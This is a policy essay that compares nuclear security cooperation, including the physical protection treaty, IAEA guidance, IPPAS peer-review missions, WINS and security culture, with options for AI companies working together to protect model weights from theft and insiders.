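# Nuclear security peer review and best-practice exchange as models for cooperation on AI lab security

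## Nuclear security cooperation and the problem of protecting AI models

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material. For three decades, governments and nuclear site operators have helped one another with it. They invite foreign specialists to review their defences, write guidance together, send staff to shared workshops, and run programmes meant to keep employees from growing careless. Nearly all of this is voluntary, and no outside body verifies the results.

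The companies that train the most capable AI models also need to protect them. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Nuclear states and operators help improve one another's security. Could AI companies do the same without treaties, inspectors or exposure of their defences? The comparison needs some care, because the nuclear arrangement does include a treaty, though it demands little, and the best-known nuclear inspectors work on a different problem.

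### Security, safeguards and safety

Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and carry out safeguards, which verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards are binding, but that does not guarantee access. In June 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026), the agency insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Yet it was still asking Iran to let inspections resume fully, a year after the bombing of the country's nuclear sites.

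Nuclear security works differently. In September 2026 the same government told the agency's board that responsibility for nuclear security rests exclusively with each state, and that the agency's role is to assist on request (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026, from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna). This position is orthodox, however contentious Iran's others may be. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) uses almost the same wording in its second paragraph.

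Nuclear safeguards and nuclear security address different threats. Safeguards inspectors check whether the state itself is building a bomb, while in nuclear security the state tries to stop thieves, saboteurs and disloyal employees. A state protecting its facilities from these people has a legitimate reason to keep the floor plans from foreigners, which a state suspected of building a bomb does not.

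Nuclear safety, the prevention of accidents, is also a separate field from nuclear security. Accidents aren't deliberate, so engineers can publish the causes of a pump failure with little worry, but a published account of how an intruder got past a fence may help the next intruder. The committee that oversees the IAEA's security guidance discussed the overlap between safety and security at length in 2025 and agreed to keep the frameworks separate but coordinated, according to a summary by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), *Chair's report* (2025).

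### What the Convention requires and what it leaves alone

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. Physical protection means the barriers, detection, guards and procedures that keep intruders and insiders from nuclear material and facilities. The original text, reprinted with its later Amendment in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), sets protection levels only for material in international transport. For instance, escorts must keep the most sensitive shipments under constant surveillance. For material that stays within a country, the 1980 text requires states to make theft a crime and help recover stolen material, but otherwise does not affect their sovereign rights.

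Widening the treaty took most of two decades. Experts convened by the IAEA's head first raised the idea in 1998 (Herbach and Pitts-Kiefer, 2015). After 18 months of work, an expert group agreed that protection had to improve but not that the Convention needed revising. As a compromise, it recommended in May 2001 that lawyers and technical experts draft a narrow amendment, according to *Current Topics*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The group also wrote a set of principles, drawing on earlier work for the 1994 nuclear safety convention. States adopted the Amendment in July 2005, but two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it before it could take effect. Nicaragua's ratification in April 2016 met that threshold (World Nuclear News, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, 2016). The Amendment took effect the following month, nearly 11 years after its adoption.

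The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* describes the Convention and Amendment as still the only binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and facilities, and lists 165 parties to the Convention and 138 to the Amendment as of July 2025. The other 27 parties are still bound only by the original text, which centres on transport.

A party to the Amendment must maintain a protection regime for its civilian nuclear material and facilities, with laws, a competent authority to apply them, and measures against theft and sabotage. It must also apply twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Operators carry the prime responsibility for protecting their sites, defences are layered, and protection increases with the material's attractiveness and the harm its loss could cause. Every organisation involved should give due priority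 to security culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine whether staff take threats seriously. One principle calls for inspections and effective sanctions, but each state uses its own inspectors.

Another principle is that protection should be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat. Many states turn that evaluation into a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a facility must be able to withstand. The details are normally secret, because an attacker who knew them could plan to exceed them. The amended treaty does not appear to contain any mandatory criteria for assessing the threat, as the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, observed. But states do share the method. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA held seven workshops on threat assessment and the design basis threat, in places including Chakri in Pakistan,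 Yaoundé and Tashkent. Officials could learn how to write such a document without showing anyone their own.

Under the treaty, parties "shall" consult one another about protecting material in international transport, but "may" choose whether to consult about protecting material and facilities at home. No party has to share information if doing so would break its own law or jeopardise physical protection, and a state that receives information in confidence needs the sender's consent to pass it on. The treaty does not cover military material. This is a large gap, since 22 countries hold hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium across weapons programmes and civilian use, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The Arms Control Association noted that the new requirements came with no provisions for verifying compliance and no penalties for states that fail to comply.

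The treaty gives each state a duty to protect and a rough list of what protection involves, but leaves implementation to the state. Most of the practical cooperation developed outside the treaty. The agency's peer review service dates from 1995, ten years before states adopted the Amendment. This is somewhat encouraging for AI developers who hope to cooperate without a treaty, though nuclear operators, unlike most AI developers, already worked under national licences and inspectors.

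### How states write common guidance

The treaty contains very little detail, so the specifics are in guidance. The IAEA published its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and reissued them in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, the name specialists still use. In 2006 the agency began the Nuclear Security Series, which now has more than 40 publications in four tiers. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) explains how they fit together.

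| Tier | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | The objective and essential elements of a national regime, mainly for senior decision makers | No. 20 |
| Recommendations | What a state should require of its regulators and operators | No. 13 (INFCIRC/225), No. 14, No. 15 |
| Implementing Guides | How to carry out the recommendations | No. 27-G, on physical protection |
| Technical Guidance | Specific methods | No. 40-T, a handbook on designing protection systems |

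None of this binds a state unless it is written into a binding rule or agreement. Regulators copy INFCIRC/225 into national rules, and supplier countries cite it in their agreements with customers. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, use it as the test of "effective physical protection" when they export certain nuclear material and equipment, according to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the agency's plan for the next edition. A country that wants to buy such goods may therefore have to follow the voluntary guidance as a condition of sale. Even so, many regulators told Lackner that they follow the spirit of the document rather than its every word.

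AI security guidance could become binding in the same way, through contracts and without a treaty. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes an option in which the US government would buy AI only from developers that meet its security requirements.

The drawback of the nuclear method is that it is slow. The IAEA is now revising its four "top-tier" publications, the Fundamentals and the three Recommendations, together. The review of No. 13 began in 2019. At three meetings, more than 100 participants from more than 60 states considered whether the text needed changing. In December 2020 the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which is open to every member state, recommended a limited revision. The committee approved a formal proposal only at the end of 2024.

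The IAEA plan then sets out the rest of a 14-step procedure. Agency staff and national experts draft the text from January 2025 to February 2027. The committee and five others that deal with safety and emergencies review the draft in June 2027. Member states have four months to comment, the drafters have another four to respond, and the committees review the text again in June 2028. After editing, publication is planned for the second quarter of 2029, ten years after the review began and 18 years after the edition it replaces.

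Lackner points out that the 2011 edition mentions cyber attack in two places and never uses the term "computer security", but, like the agency, wants the revision kept modest. Every member state has to agree to each change. Some agreements also cite a particular edition, so an ambitious rewrite would take years to reach national practice and might overlap with the next revision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, asks for a more extensive revision. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) includes a draft paragraph under which states would run dedicated programmes against insiders, people with authorised access who steal, sabotage or help an outsider do so.

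Both papers accept that technical detail belongs in the lower tiers, where the agency can change it faster, and the record supports them. Between 2011 and 2024 the agency issued 29 new publications and 7 revisions in the series, while No. 13 remained unchanged. For AI developers, whose systems change within months, the layered structure looks worth copying, but not a procedure that needs every participant's consent at every stage.

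### What AI developers have to protect, and from whom

Missing plutonium leaves a gap in an inventory, and the Convention obliges states to help recover it. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and no one can be confident of having recovered every copy. Protecting weights therefore depends almost entirely on preventing theft or catching it while it is under way.

Developers also need to protect their training methods, the techniques that let a company build a better model with the same computing power. A departing employee can leave with many of these memorized. Internal systems need protection too, because an intruder who reaches the code, the training data or the computers used for training could tamper with the model without stealing anything, which is the nearest AI equivalent of sabotage.

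Criminals may want model weights to sell or misuse, and foreign intelligence services may want them for their own governments. Insiders can help either group. NTI reports that insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 2014, an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium, and investigators never identified the person. Belgium responded by increasing surveillance and making wider use of rules requiring two or three people to be present for sensitive work. An AI developer could similarly require two employees to approve any bulk transfer of weights.

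State attackers fit the nuclear precedent less well. Nuclear security grew up around terrorists and thieves, and NTI treats heightened state-level risk as a recent addition that lies outside the IAEA's traditional purview. For AI developers, state services were part of the problem from the start. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, another RAND study, made them the upper end of a scale of five security levels, each of which describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

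- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional attackers looking for easy opportunities.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state cyber services.
- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The study judged that developers could not reach the fifth level at the time and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The scale works much like a public design basis threat, and it gives developers common terms for comparing their security goals without describing their defences. But it lacks the authority of the nuclear version, because a government tells a nuclear operator which attackers to prepare for, while a developer under no such rule chooses its own level.

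Mitch and colleagues found that some AI developers had made voluntary security commitments, but that inconsistent approaches and competitive pressure cast doubt on whether self-regulation was enough. They studied seven American compliance regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then developed four options: government-enforced standards, authorisation for federal purchasing, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with government help. They rated the last option low both for the security it would achieve and for how likely developers would be to comply, though these ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Because that option relies on help from government, and the cases were all domestic systems for enforcing standards, the study leaves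 open how much developers could gain by reviewing one another.

### Four mechanisms and five positions

Nuclear states and operators help one another in four main ways. Through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), foreign specialists confidentially review a state's security arrangements at its request, as the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) describes. The Nuclear Security Series provides common guidance, which the reviewers use as a benchmark. Practitioners exchange experience and train through bodies such as the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental organisation in Vienna. Security culture programmes try to improve the habits of staff at nuclear sites.

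People can draw five different conclusions about AI security from this record. The first is that developers should invite confidential peer review, because a company will show its weak points only to colleagues who cannot punish it. The second is that developers should rely more on regular exchange among security staff and on security culture, which reach more people than an occasional review does. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the largest developers, already offers a venue for this. The third is that peer review should have consequences, so that a company that ignores the findings loses money or reputation. The fourth is that binding rules and independent audits are needed, because firms in a commercial race probably won't spend enough on security until a government makes them. The fifth and most sceptical is that developers should share very little, and only with people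 they have vetted, because any description of a defence is useful to an attacker.

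## The case for confidential peer review by invitation

People who want AI developers to open their security to confidential peer review can point to IPPAS, which has sent foreign specialists into more than 60 countries since 1996. They argue that the people who run a site's security usually know or suspect where it is weak, but have good reasons to keep quiet. If they tell the regulator, it may penalise them. If word gets out, the public may lose confidence and an attacker may learn where to strike. IPPAS reviewers cannot fine an operator or take away its licence, and they promise not to pass on what they see, so a host can ask them about whatever worries it most.

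Hosts describe the benefit similarly. Finland had received three missions by 2023. That year its chief nuclear regulator, Petteri Tiippana, wrote in *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, an IAEA brochure marking the 100th mission, that Finnish specialists could exchange information with the visitors in confidence. He called this "one of the key benefits of IPPAS missions not available elsewhere". Finland was using the findings of its 2022 mission to rewrite its Nuclear Energy Act. It also lends specialists to missions abroad, and Tiippana expected them to bring back ideas.

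Bernard Stauffer of the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate added that an outside view "shows possible blind spots" in a host's security. Stauffer spoke while Switzerland was preparing for a follow-up mission, at an event covered in the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, a news report on the same milestone. Stauffer advised hosts to treat a visit as a chance to challenge their own system, "but not as a grading".

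These comments come from the agency's own publicity, which would be unlikely to feature a host that regretted its mission. The list of hosts is better evidence. By 2016, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had received missions and China had asked for one (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016, *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*). The IAEA has since sent reviewers to a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, an American laboratory best known for engineering nuclear weapons. These countries have as much sensitive information to protect as any, and they don't need the agency's training or equipment, so they presumably found the confidentiality rules good enough. They may also have wanted to set an example, since governments were then promising one another to make wider use of IPPAS as part of a series of nuclear security summits.

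### From smuggling cases to a standing service

Nuclear smuggling cases in the early 1990s made governments more aware that nuclear material needed protection from theft. In 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors saw a need for a voluntary advisory service, and the agency launched IPPAS. The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia the following year. According to Nilsson and colleagues, reviewers used the Convention and INFCIRC/225 as benchmarks and gave priority to the material most useful for weapons. As later editions of INFCIRC/225 put more weight on sabotage, the reviews did too.

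The 1998 conference paper *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* explained that IPPAS was voluntary from the start because security is each state's own responsibility. The agency therefore had to offer a service that states would ask for.

The service grew as states asked for help with other problems, and the agency often tried out a new subject on real missions before finishing the formal module. Reviewers first looked at the security of radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and industry, in Ghana in 2007, then in Georgia in 2008 and four more countries in 2009. The agency officially added that module in November 2014. It developed the computer security module faster, starting work in 2011, including the subject in a mission to the United Kingdom later that year, and completing the module in 2012.

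A host can now choose from five modules, together or separately:

| Module | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1. National regime | Laws, the regulator, licensing, threat assessment, coordination with police and intelligence agencies, plans for responding to an attack |
| 2. Nuclear facility | A site's security plan, guards, staff vetting, alarms, barriers and exercises |
| 3. Transport | The same questions for material on the move |
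| 4. Radioactive material | Rules, sites and transport for radioactive sources; designed to stand alone for countries that have no nuclear material |
| 5. Information and computer security | National policy and regulations, then access controls and network defences at particular sites |

A sixth module would cover nuclear material accounting and control, the records and measurements an operator uses to track how much material it has and whether any is missing. In 2023 the IAEA expected to add the module soon, but in May 2025 it still described it as under development. The IAEA's plans for 2025 included finishing the module and putting it on its nuclear security portal, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary *核セキュリティに関する動向* ("Trends in nuclear security"). The IAEA does not appear to have announced a launch since.

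### How a state invites reviewers

The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) sets out the procedure and replaced the *IPPAS Guidelines* (1999). The IAEA still lists the 2014 edition as No. 29 in its Services Series, apparently with no successor.

A government that is interested but undecided can ask the agency for a meeting or a workshop on how missions work. The agency starts a mission only after the government sends a formal letter to its Division of Nuclear Security and names a contact. The agency then appoints one of its staff as technical officer to organise the visit and, with the host's consent, picks an experienced specialist from a member state as team leader.

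Three to four months before the mission, the technical officer and the team leader travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting with the regulator, other government bodies and the site operators. They settle which modules the mission will cover, which sites the team will visit, whom it will interview and how it will handle confidential notes. The agency recommends starting with the national review, but the choice of modules depends on what the country has or plans to build. A country that uses radioactive sources only in medicine, mining and farming might want modules 4 and 5, while one planning its first power reactor might want only module 1.

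The agency then assembles the rest of the team. Nilsson and colleagues put the usual number at five to nine invited experts. The experts have different skills, such as nuclear law, guard forces or computer security, and the agency tries to include people from countries that regulate in different ways. The host sees a short CV for each candidate before the agency sends any invitations, and must formally approve the final team.

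This approval matters because the agency treats all team members as equally trustworthy during the mission. A host presumably can't show a document to a reviewer from a friendly country and withhold it from another reviewer, so it needs to raise any concerns about a particular person or nationality before the team arrives. An AI developer would surely want the same right to turn down a reviewer who works for a competitor.

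At least a month before the visit, the host supplies background documents in English. These include its security laws and regulations, an account of how its regulator licenses and inspects sites, and public information about the sites to be visited. The host shares sensitive documents only after the team arrives in the country. The agency also suggests that the host first assess itself, using the sample questions in the guidelines. In 2025 the agency was still preparing separate self-assessment guidelines for IPPAS, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). Self-assessment reveals nothing to foreigners and may find some of the same gaps as a mission, so part of a mission's benefit may come from having a scheduled visit to prepare for. An AI developer could assess itself in the same way without inviting outside reviewers.

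### Two weeks of interviews and site visits

A mission normally lasts ten working days. Before it begins, the technical officer and team leader brief the reviewers for a few hours to a day. At the opening meeting, the host describes its nuclear programme and its security arrangements. The reviewers then read documents, interview officials and site staff, and watch security measures in operation. With the host's agreement, they may also observe an emergency exercise or sit in on an inspection by the national regulator.

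The IAEA considers interviews possibly the most important part of a mission. It tells reviewers to hold open discussions, not interrogations or tests, and to use the sample questions as conversation prompts rather than a yes/no checklist. Interviews also let reviewers compare written procedures with actual practice. For example, a procedure might require two people to open a storeroom, but staff might explain that only one person is there at night.

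The team meets every working day to compare the strengths and weaknesses they have seen and decide what needs another look. Each reviewer writes technical notes on an assigned area, which the others then review. The host therefore receives advice agreed on by reviewers from several countries, which should filter out any one reviewer's habit of recommending what their own country does.

Towards the end of the visit, the reviewers discuss a working draft of their report with the host. The host can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording, and the team needs the host's agreement to include any photograph, diagram or drawing. The procedure gives the host no veto over the findings, though a determined host could probably get some phrases softened. At an exit meeting, the team leader presents the results and hands over a draft report, and the host then has four weeks to comment. The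 technical officer finalises the report in consultation with the team leader, and the host receives it about two months after the mission.

The process usually takes nine to twelve months from formal request to final report. Nilsson and colleagues allowed up to a year and a half from the start of planning. That is tolerable for a reactor, whose fences and gates will probably stay the same throughout, but an AI developer may have rebuilt much of its computing system by the end.

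The host can ask for a follow-up mission, ideally three to five years later. The agency sends back as many of the original reviewers as it can. They ask which recommendations the host has carried out, how it evaluated the changes, and what obstacles remain. They also consider what else has changed, such as the threat, the law or the site. Of the first 100 missions, 22 were follow-ups.

Between visits the host can ask for help, such as training, legal drafting or better equipment, to address the weaknesses the team identified. It can also add the team's advice to its Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan, a list of needs and priorities that many states draw up with the IAEA. In 2025 the agency intended to make these plans the main way of organising help after reviews of every kind. Poorer countries have a strong reason to be frank, because admitting a weakness may bring them money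 and expertise, but a wealthy AI company would not have that incentive.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

Reviewers sort their findings into three types, mainly according to the authority behind them. A recommendation must be based on the Convention or its Amendment, on the security provisions of the agency's code of conduct for radioactive sources, or on the top two tiers of the Nuclear Security Series. It should be specific and realistic, and lead to a tangible improvement.

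A suggestion has less authority than a recommendation. Reviewers may base it on the lower tiers of the series (the Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance) or on what works well in other countries. They may attach it to a recommendation or offer it separately. A good practice is an arrangement so much better than the treaties and recommendations require that reviewers consider it a model for other countries.

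National inspections show how recommendations, suggestions and good practices differ. If a regulator never inspected the security of its nuclear sites, the team would make a recommendation, because the amended Convention calls for inspections. If the regulator did inspect, but with methods that lagged behind an Implementing Guide, the team would make a suggestion. One country has gone well beyond the minimum by permanently stationing inspectors at its power reactors and most sensitive sites, and reviewers recorded this as a good practice.

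Tying recommendations to agreed texts protects the host from reviewers' personal preferences. It also lets reviewers answer a host's objections by pointing to a treaty or to guidance that member states approved. Reviewers of AI developers would have fewer such texts, so much of their advice would probably have to be offered as suggestions.

No finding of any type binds the host. The agency strongly encourages states to act on recommendations and suggestions but leaves the decision to them. Some hosts seem to feel obliged to act. Boster Dearson Siwila, who heads Zambia's Radiation Protection Authority, said in 2023 that the country was "expected to implement" the recommendations it had just received. Little enforces that expectation beyond the host's own sense of commitment and the possibility of a return visit, which the host would have to request.

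### Who sees the report

The host decides how much sensitive information to show the team. Reviewers who are not IAEA staff sign the agency's confidentiality undertaking, and the host may also ask them to sign its own declaration. While they work, they handle notes and drafts under the host's national rules for sensitive information. If the host has not set a rule, they treat their field notes as sensitive and share them only with people who need them.

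Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all the sensitive information, both paper and electronic, and either destroys it or returns it to the host. The agency gives the host one copy of the final report and keeps one for future work with that country. It classifies the report as highly confidential, limits access to staff who need it, and does not give any part to a third party without the host government's express permission.

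Reviewers who have spent two weeks studying a country's nuclear security go home with a fair idea of where it is weak, whatever happens to their notes. The host therefore has to rely on its choice of reviewers, their signed promises and its own judgement about what to show them. Reciprocity probably helps, since a country that sends reviewers abroad may one day receive some itself and so has an interest in seeing the rules respected.

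The public learns very little about these reviews. The agency announces missions in press releases, as far as its confidentiality arrangements with the host allow. According to Nilsson and colleagues, a release normally gives the dates and the team leader's name, but not the team's findings. They concluded that the review system does not provide substantive information about how sound a country's security arrangements are. A neighbouring government can learn that a mission took place, but not how the reviewers judged the host's security.

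Nilsson and colleagues thought that the agency and its members kept more secret than they needed to. Most of what a national review covers, such as laws, principles and the duties of the regulator, is not confidential. Reviews of individual sites are more sensitive because they cover procedures that an intruder could use. The Netherlands, Hungary and Canada have published the results for their national regulatory systems.

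These three cases suggest that a host can publish findings about its rules without exposing its defences, but they don't show that publication should be compulsory. A host that chooses to publish has already read the report and found its contents acceptable. If hosts knew in advance that findings would become public, some might invite fewer reviews or say less in interviews. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect.

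### What a mission can and cannot judge

The IAEA does not claim that a completed mission proves a country's nuclear sites are secure. It describes a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". Reviewers "can and should be judgmental", but they accept different ways of reaching the same goal and rely on their combined experience rather than a pass mark.

A more serious limitation is that, as the agency warns, a team may not have the time or the secret information to judge whether a site or shipment is effectively protected. The agency's examples of such information are the design basis threat and the figures for how long barriers hold and how quickly guards respond.

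A simple calculation shows why these secrets matter. Suppose an alarm sounds when an intruder cuts a site's outer fence. The remaining barriers would delay the intruder for eight minutes, but the armed guards need ten minutes to arrive, so they would be two minutes too late. If they needed only five minutes, they would arrive with three to spare. Reviewers who can see the fence, walls and guards but do not know these two times cannot tell whether the protection would work. The eight minutes is also an estimate for a particular attacker, and a group with explosives might need only two. To judge whether eight is the right number, reviewers would have to know which attackers the state has told the site to prepare for, which is set out in the design basis threat.

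Nilsson and colleagues described facility reviews more generously, as assessing the overall effectiveness of a site's physical protection. Each description could be accurate for some hosts. The agency tells hosts that the team can be more thorough if they release more sensitive information, so a very open host might well get a real judgement of effectiveness. Another host could withhold the figures and still receive a mission and a press release, and outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

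Confidentiality seems to make hosts more open about their organisation and procedures than about their most sensitive secrets. After almost two decades of running missions under strict secrecy, the agency still warned its reviewers that they might not see the figures needed to judge whether an intruder would succeed. This somewhat weakens the case for confidential review, since the main argument for it is that it makes hosts candid.

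The choice of sites is another difficulty. A team should visit at least one site or watch a shipment, but it agrees its itinerary with the host months in advance, so the host can propose a site it is proud of and has time to tidy up. Two weeks would also be too short to see everything in a country with a large nuclear programme. Nilsson and colleagues suggested treating site visits as examples of how national rules work in practice, which is probably the most a team can claim for them.

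Still, reviewers can learn much without the secret figures by examining how the host arrives at them. The agency notes that a team can establish that a state prepares its threat assessment systematically without knowing the details. Reviewers can ask whether the intelligence agencies and the police contribute, when the state last revised the assessment, and whether site operators have received the parts they need. If operators are preparing for a threat that the state last considered ten years ago, the team can report this without seeing the assessment.

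The same approach works at individual sites, where reviewers look at how an operator tests its own protection. Some operators hold force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to get past the guards. Reviewers can ask how often the exercises take place, how hard the scenarios are, and what the operator changed after the last one. If an operator has never held a realistic test, reviewers can identify that problem without knowing the guards' response time.

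Many security failures are also ordinary. The IAEA brochure lists 100 good practices without identifying the countries, and a large share of them are routine. One site promptly disables the passes of people who are on sick leave or a long business trip, or whose contracts have ended. Another has given the police short instruction sheets so that they do not have to search a long manual during an attack. A third maintains its security equipment as strictly as its safety systems. Reviewers who can recognize these practices can also notice when they are missing. At an AI company, for example, they might find that a former employee still has a working login to the servers that hold model weights.

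Much of this depends on the quality of the reviewers. In 2016 Nilsson and colleagues found no clear criteria for reviewers' qualifications, no certification, and far too few qualified people for the number of missions they wanted. By 2023 the agency described its reviewers as specially trained in the IPPAS process. Training should make missions more consistent, but it is not the internationally accepted certificate that Nilsson and colleagues had asked for.

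Under their proposal for expanding IPPAS, international teams would concentrate on national arrangements, and the national authority would do most of the detailed evaluation of individual sites. This division of labour is sensible where the national authority can demand the secret figures, run its own tests and order improvements. Most AI developers have no such authority above them. A review on the IPPAS model might be the only outside examination of their defences, and the reviewers might never see the information needed to judge whether those defences would hold.

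## The case for exchange among practitioners and for security culture

Visiting reviewers might see a site for a few days every three to five years. The guards, engineers and managers who work there every day are the ones who notice a broken camera or a propped-open door. People who favour exchange among practitioners therefore want to connect security staff at different sites so that good ideas spread. They also want to improve the security habits of everyone else who holds a pass. Neither step requires agreement between governments.

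Charles Curtis, a former president of NTI, applied the argument to AI at the 15th anniversary of WINS. According to NTI, he said that guardrails and regulatory systems for AI were important but would not be effective alone, and that the lesson of WINS was that AI needs best practices too. Curtis was the first chair of the WINS board, so he is not a neutral judge of the institute. But his claim is modest, since he treats exchange only as an addition to rules.

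### How practitioners got their own institute

Curtis first proposed the institute in 2005 to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a professional society. As he later described in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting*, governments had by then launched several programmes to keep nuclear material from terrorists, but nobody had a plan to identify the world's best security practices or put them in place at every site. He thought regulators could not do this efficiently, but the profession could do it voluntarily.

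INMM members formed a committee, which NTI and the US Department of Energy (DOE) joined. The organisers tested the idea at workshops in Prague and Baden and in a pilot programme in Norway. Corey Hinderstein, whom NTI hired in 2006 to help create the institute, told Mimi Hall of NTI that the organisers also asked people how they would use such an organisation. They took care to win over the IAEA's leaders, who might otherwise have seen the institute as a competitor.

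Nuclear safety offered a model for exchange among security practitioners. After the Chernobyl accident, power companies set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators to share information and review one another's plants. Sam Nunn, a former US senator who was then NTI's co-chairman, pointed out in *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn* that security professionals had nothing equivalent.

WINS opened in Vienna in September 2008. According to NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, NTI committed $3 million with the help of a foundation, DOE matched that amount, and Norway gave $100,000 to help security staff from developing countries take part. The first director, Roger Howsley, had run security for British Nuclear Fuels, a group with 17,000 employees in 16 countries. He argued that site operators have first-line responsibility for their material and that the institute would fill dangerous gaps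 left by governments and international regulators.

The founders had to show that security staff could talk usefully without giving away secrets. Howsley judged that the pilot and the early workshops had proved they could. This was the organisers' assessment of their own events, though the IAEA's workshops on the design basis threat rely on the same principle.

### What WINS offers and who pays for it

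WINS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 10,406 members in 169 countries at the end of 2025, up from about 5,000 in 139 countries in 2018. Members are individuals, and WINS verifies each applicant's credentials in two stages. An exchange for AI security staff would need a similar check, probably a stricter one.

WINS held 17 events in 2025, with 713 participants. Some were practical. In Mexico, 29 people from six countries visited a nuclear research institute and acted as outside evaluators of its cybersecurity. In Vienna, participants from 15 places, including Ukraine, Iraq and Libya, worked through a scenario on protecting radioactive sources in wartime. More than half of the year's participants (419) attended webinars.

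The institute also publishes best-practice guides. Each includes a self-assessment questionnaire and a maturity scale, so an organisation can rate itself and see how to improve. In 2025 WINS updated its guide on insider threats and published a new one on transporting radioactive sources. The guides are voluntary, but they sometimes influence regulation. An official at Zambia's Radiation Protection Authority told WINS that the guides had directly informed the country's draft nuclear security regulations.

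Individuals can earn a professional certificate from the WINS Academy, mainly through self-paced courses. The academy issued 326 certifications in 2025, bringing its alumni to 1,457, compared with 334 certified people in 2018. WINS awarded 343 scholarships in 2025 and sold only 96 full courses, so donors apparently supported most learners.

WINS also sends experts, for a fee, to review an organisation's security culture or cybersecurity. These reviews are confidential and the results belong to the host, much as with an IPPAS mission, but a company can order a WINS review without going through its government. An AI developer could buy a similar review if a suitable body existed.

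This work is inexpensive. WINS lists 17 staff and had income of about €3.9 million, about €3.5 million of it from delivering programmes and the rest from corporate donations and other sources. Governments finance much of the programme work. In 2025 Norway supported a project on regional cooperation in West Africa, Sweden paid for scholarships for young Ukrainians, and Canada supported a course for trainers in South Africa. NTI has not been a main funder since its founding grant. AI developers could easily afford an institute of this size, but one that depended on a handful of companies might hesitate to tell them unwelcome things.

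### What participation figures leave out

WINS can count members, participants and certificates, but its figures do not show whether any site became harder to steal from. A certificate shows that someone passed an exam, but that person may work for an employer who won't pay for repairs.

At the institute's tenth anniversary, Nunn said that more than 80% of members had reported in a survey the year before that they had modified and improved their security practices because of WINS. That figure may not hold for the whole membership, since people who find an institute useful are presumably more likely to answer its survey. In 2025, about 650 members responded to the annual survey, roughly 6% of the total. WINS also recorded 100% satisfaction among event participants, which does not help it decide which events to drop.

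Howsley's argument for WINS was about the operators who look after nuclear material, but industry supplies at most 17% of members, since no category of employer accounts for more than that. The others include regulators, teachers, consultants, police and other officials. At events, industry supplies 29% of participants. Regulators and teachers can also improve security, but they can't fix weaknesses at a site themselves.

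None of this means that exchange fails. A workshop might justify a year's budget by prompting one site to disable former employees' passes, and that change would not appear in any of these numbers. To find out whether workshops lead to such changes, WINS could ask participants to name one change they intend to make, then check six months later, ideally with the employer, whether they made it. An AI security exchange should include this check from its first meeting, when people are most likely to agree to it.

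### The IAEA's model of security culture

Exchange mostly reaches specialists, while a security culture programme aims to reach everyone, including the engineer who holds a door open for a stranger and the manager who postpones a repair. The standard model comes from the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (Nuclear Security Series No. 7, 2008). The model starts with people's beliefs and builds up to what an assessor can observe.

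| Part of the model | What it covers | An illustrative sign |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | Whether people accept that there is a credible threat and that security is important | Staff can explain who might want to attack the site and why |
| Management systems | Policy, training, maintenance, vetting, drills, feedback | Repairs to alarms have deadlines, and someone checks them |
| Leaders' behaviour | Decisions, oversight, communication, the example managers set | A director queues for the same search as everyone else |
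| Staff behaviour | Following procedures, vigilance, accountability, teamwork | A technician reports an unfamiliar device |

The argument for security culture is that people who don't believe in the threat will treat security rules as a nuisance and find ways round them. Employees at a site that has had no serious incident in 30 years may conclude from experience that the precautions are unnecessary. Management systems are meant to keep them careful anyway, and leaders show whether the organisation takes its security policy seriously.

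The model can also work in the other direction. Someone who has to scan a badge at every door will soon do it without thinking, whatever they believe about terrorists. This matters when budgets are limited, because redesigning a door may change behaviour faster than a lecture about threats. Beliefs probably matter most in situations the rules do not cover, where an employee has to decide whether something odd is worth reporting.

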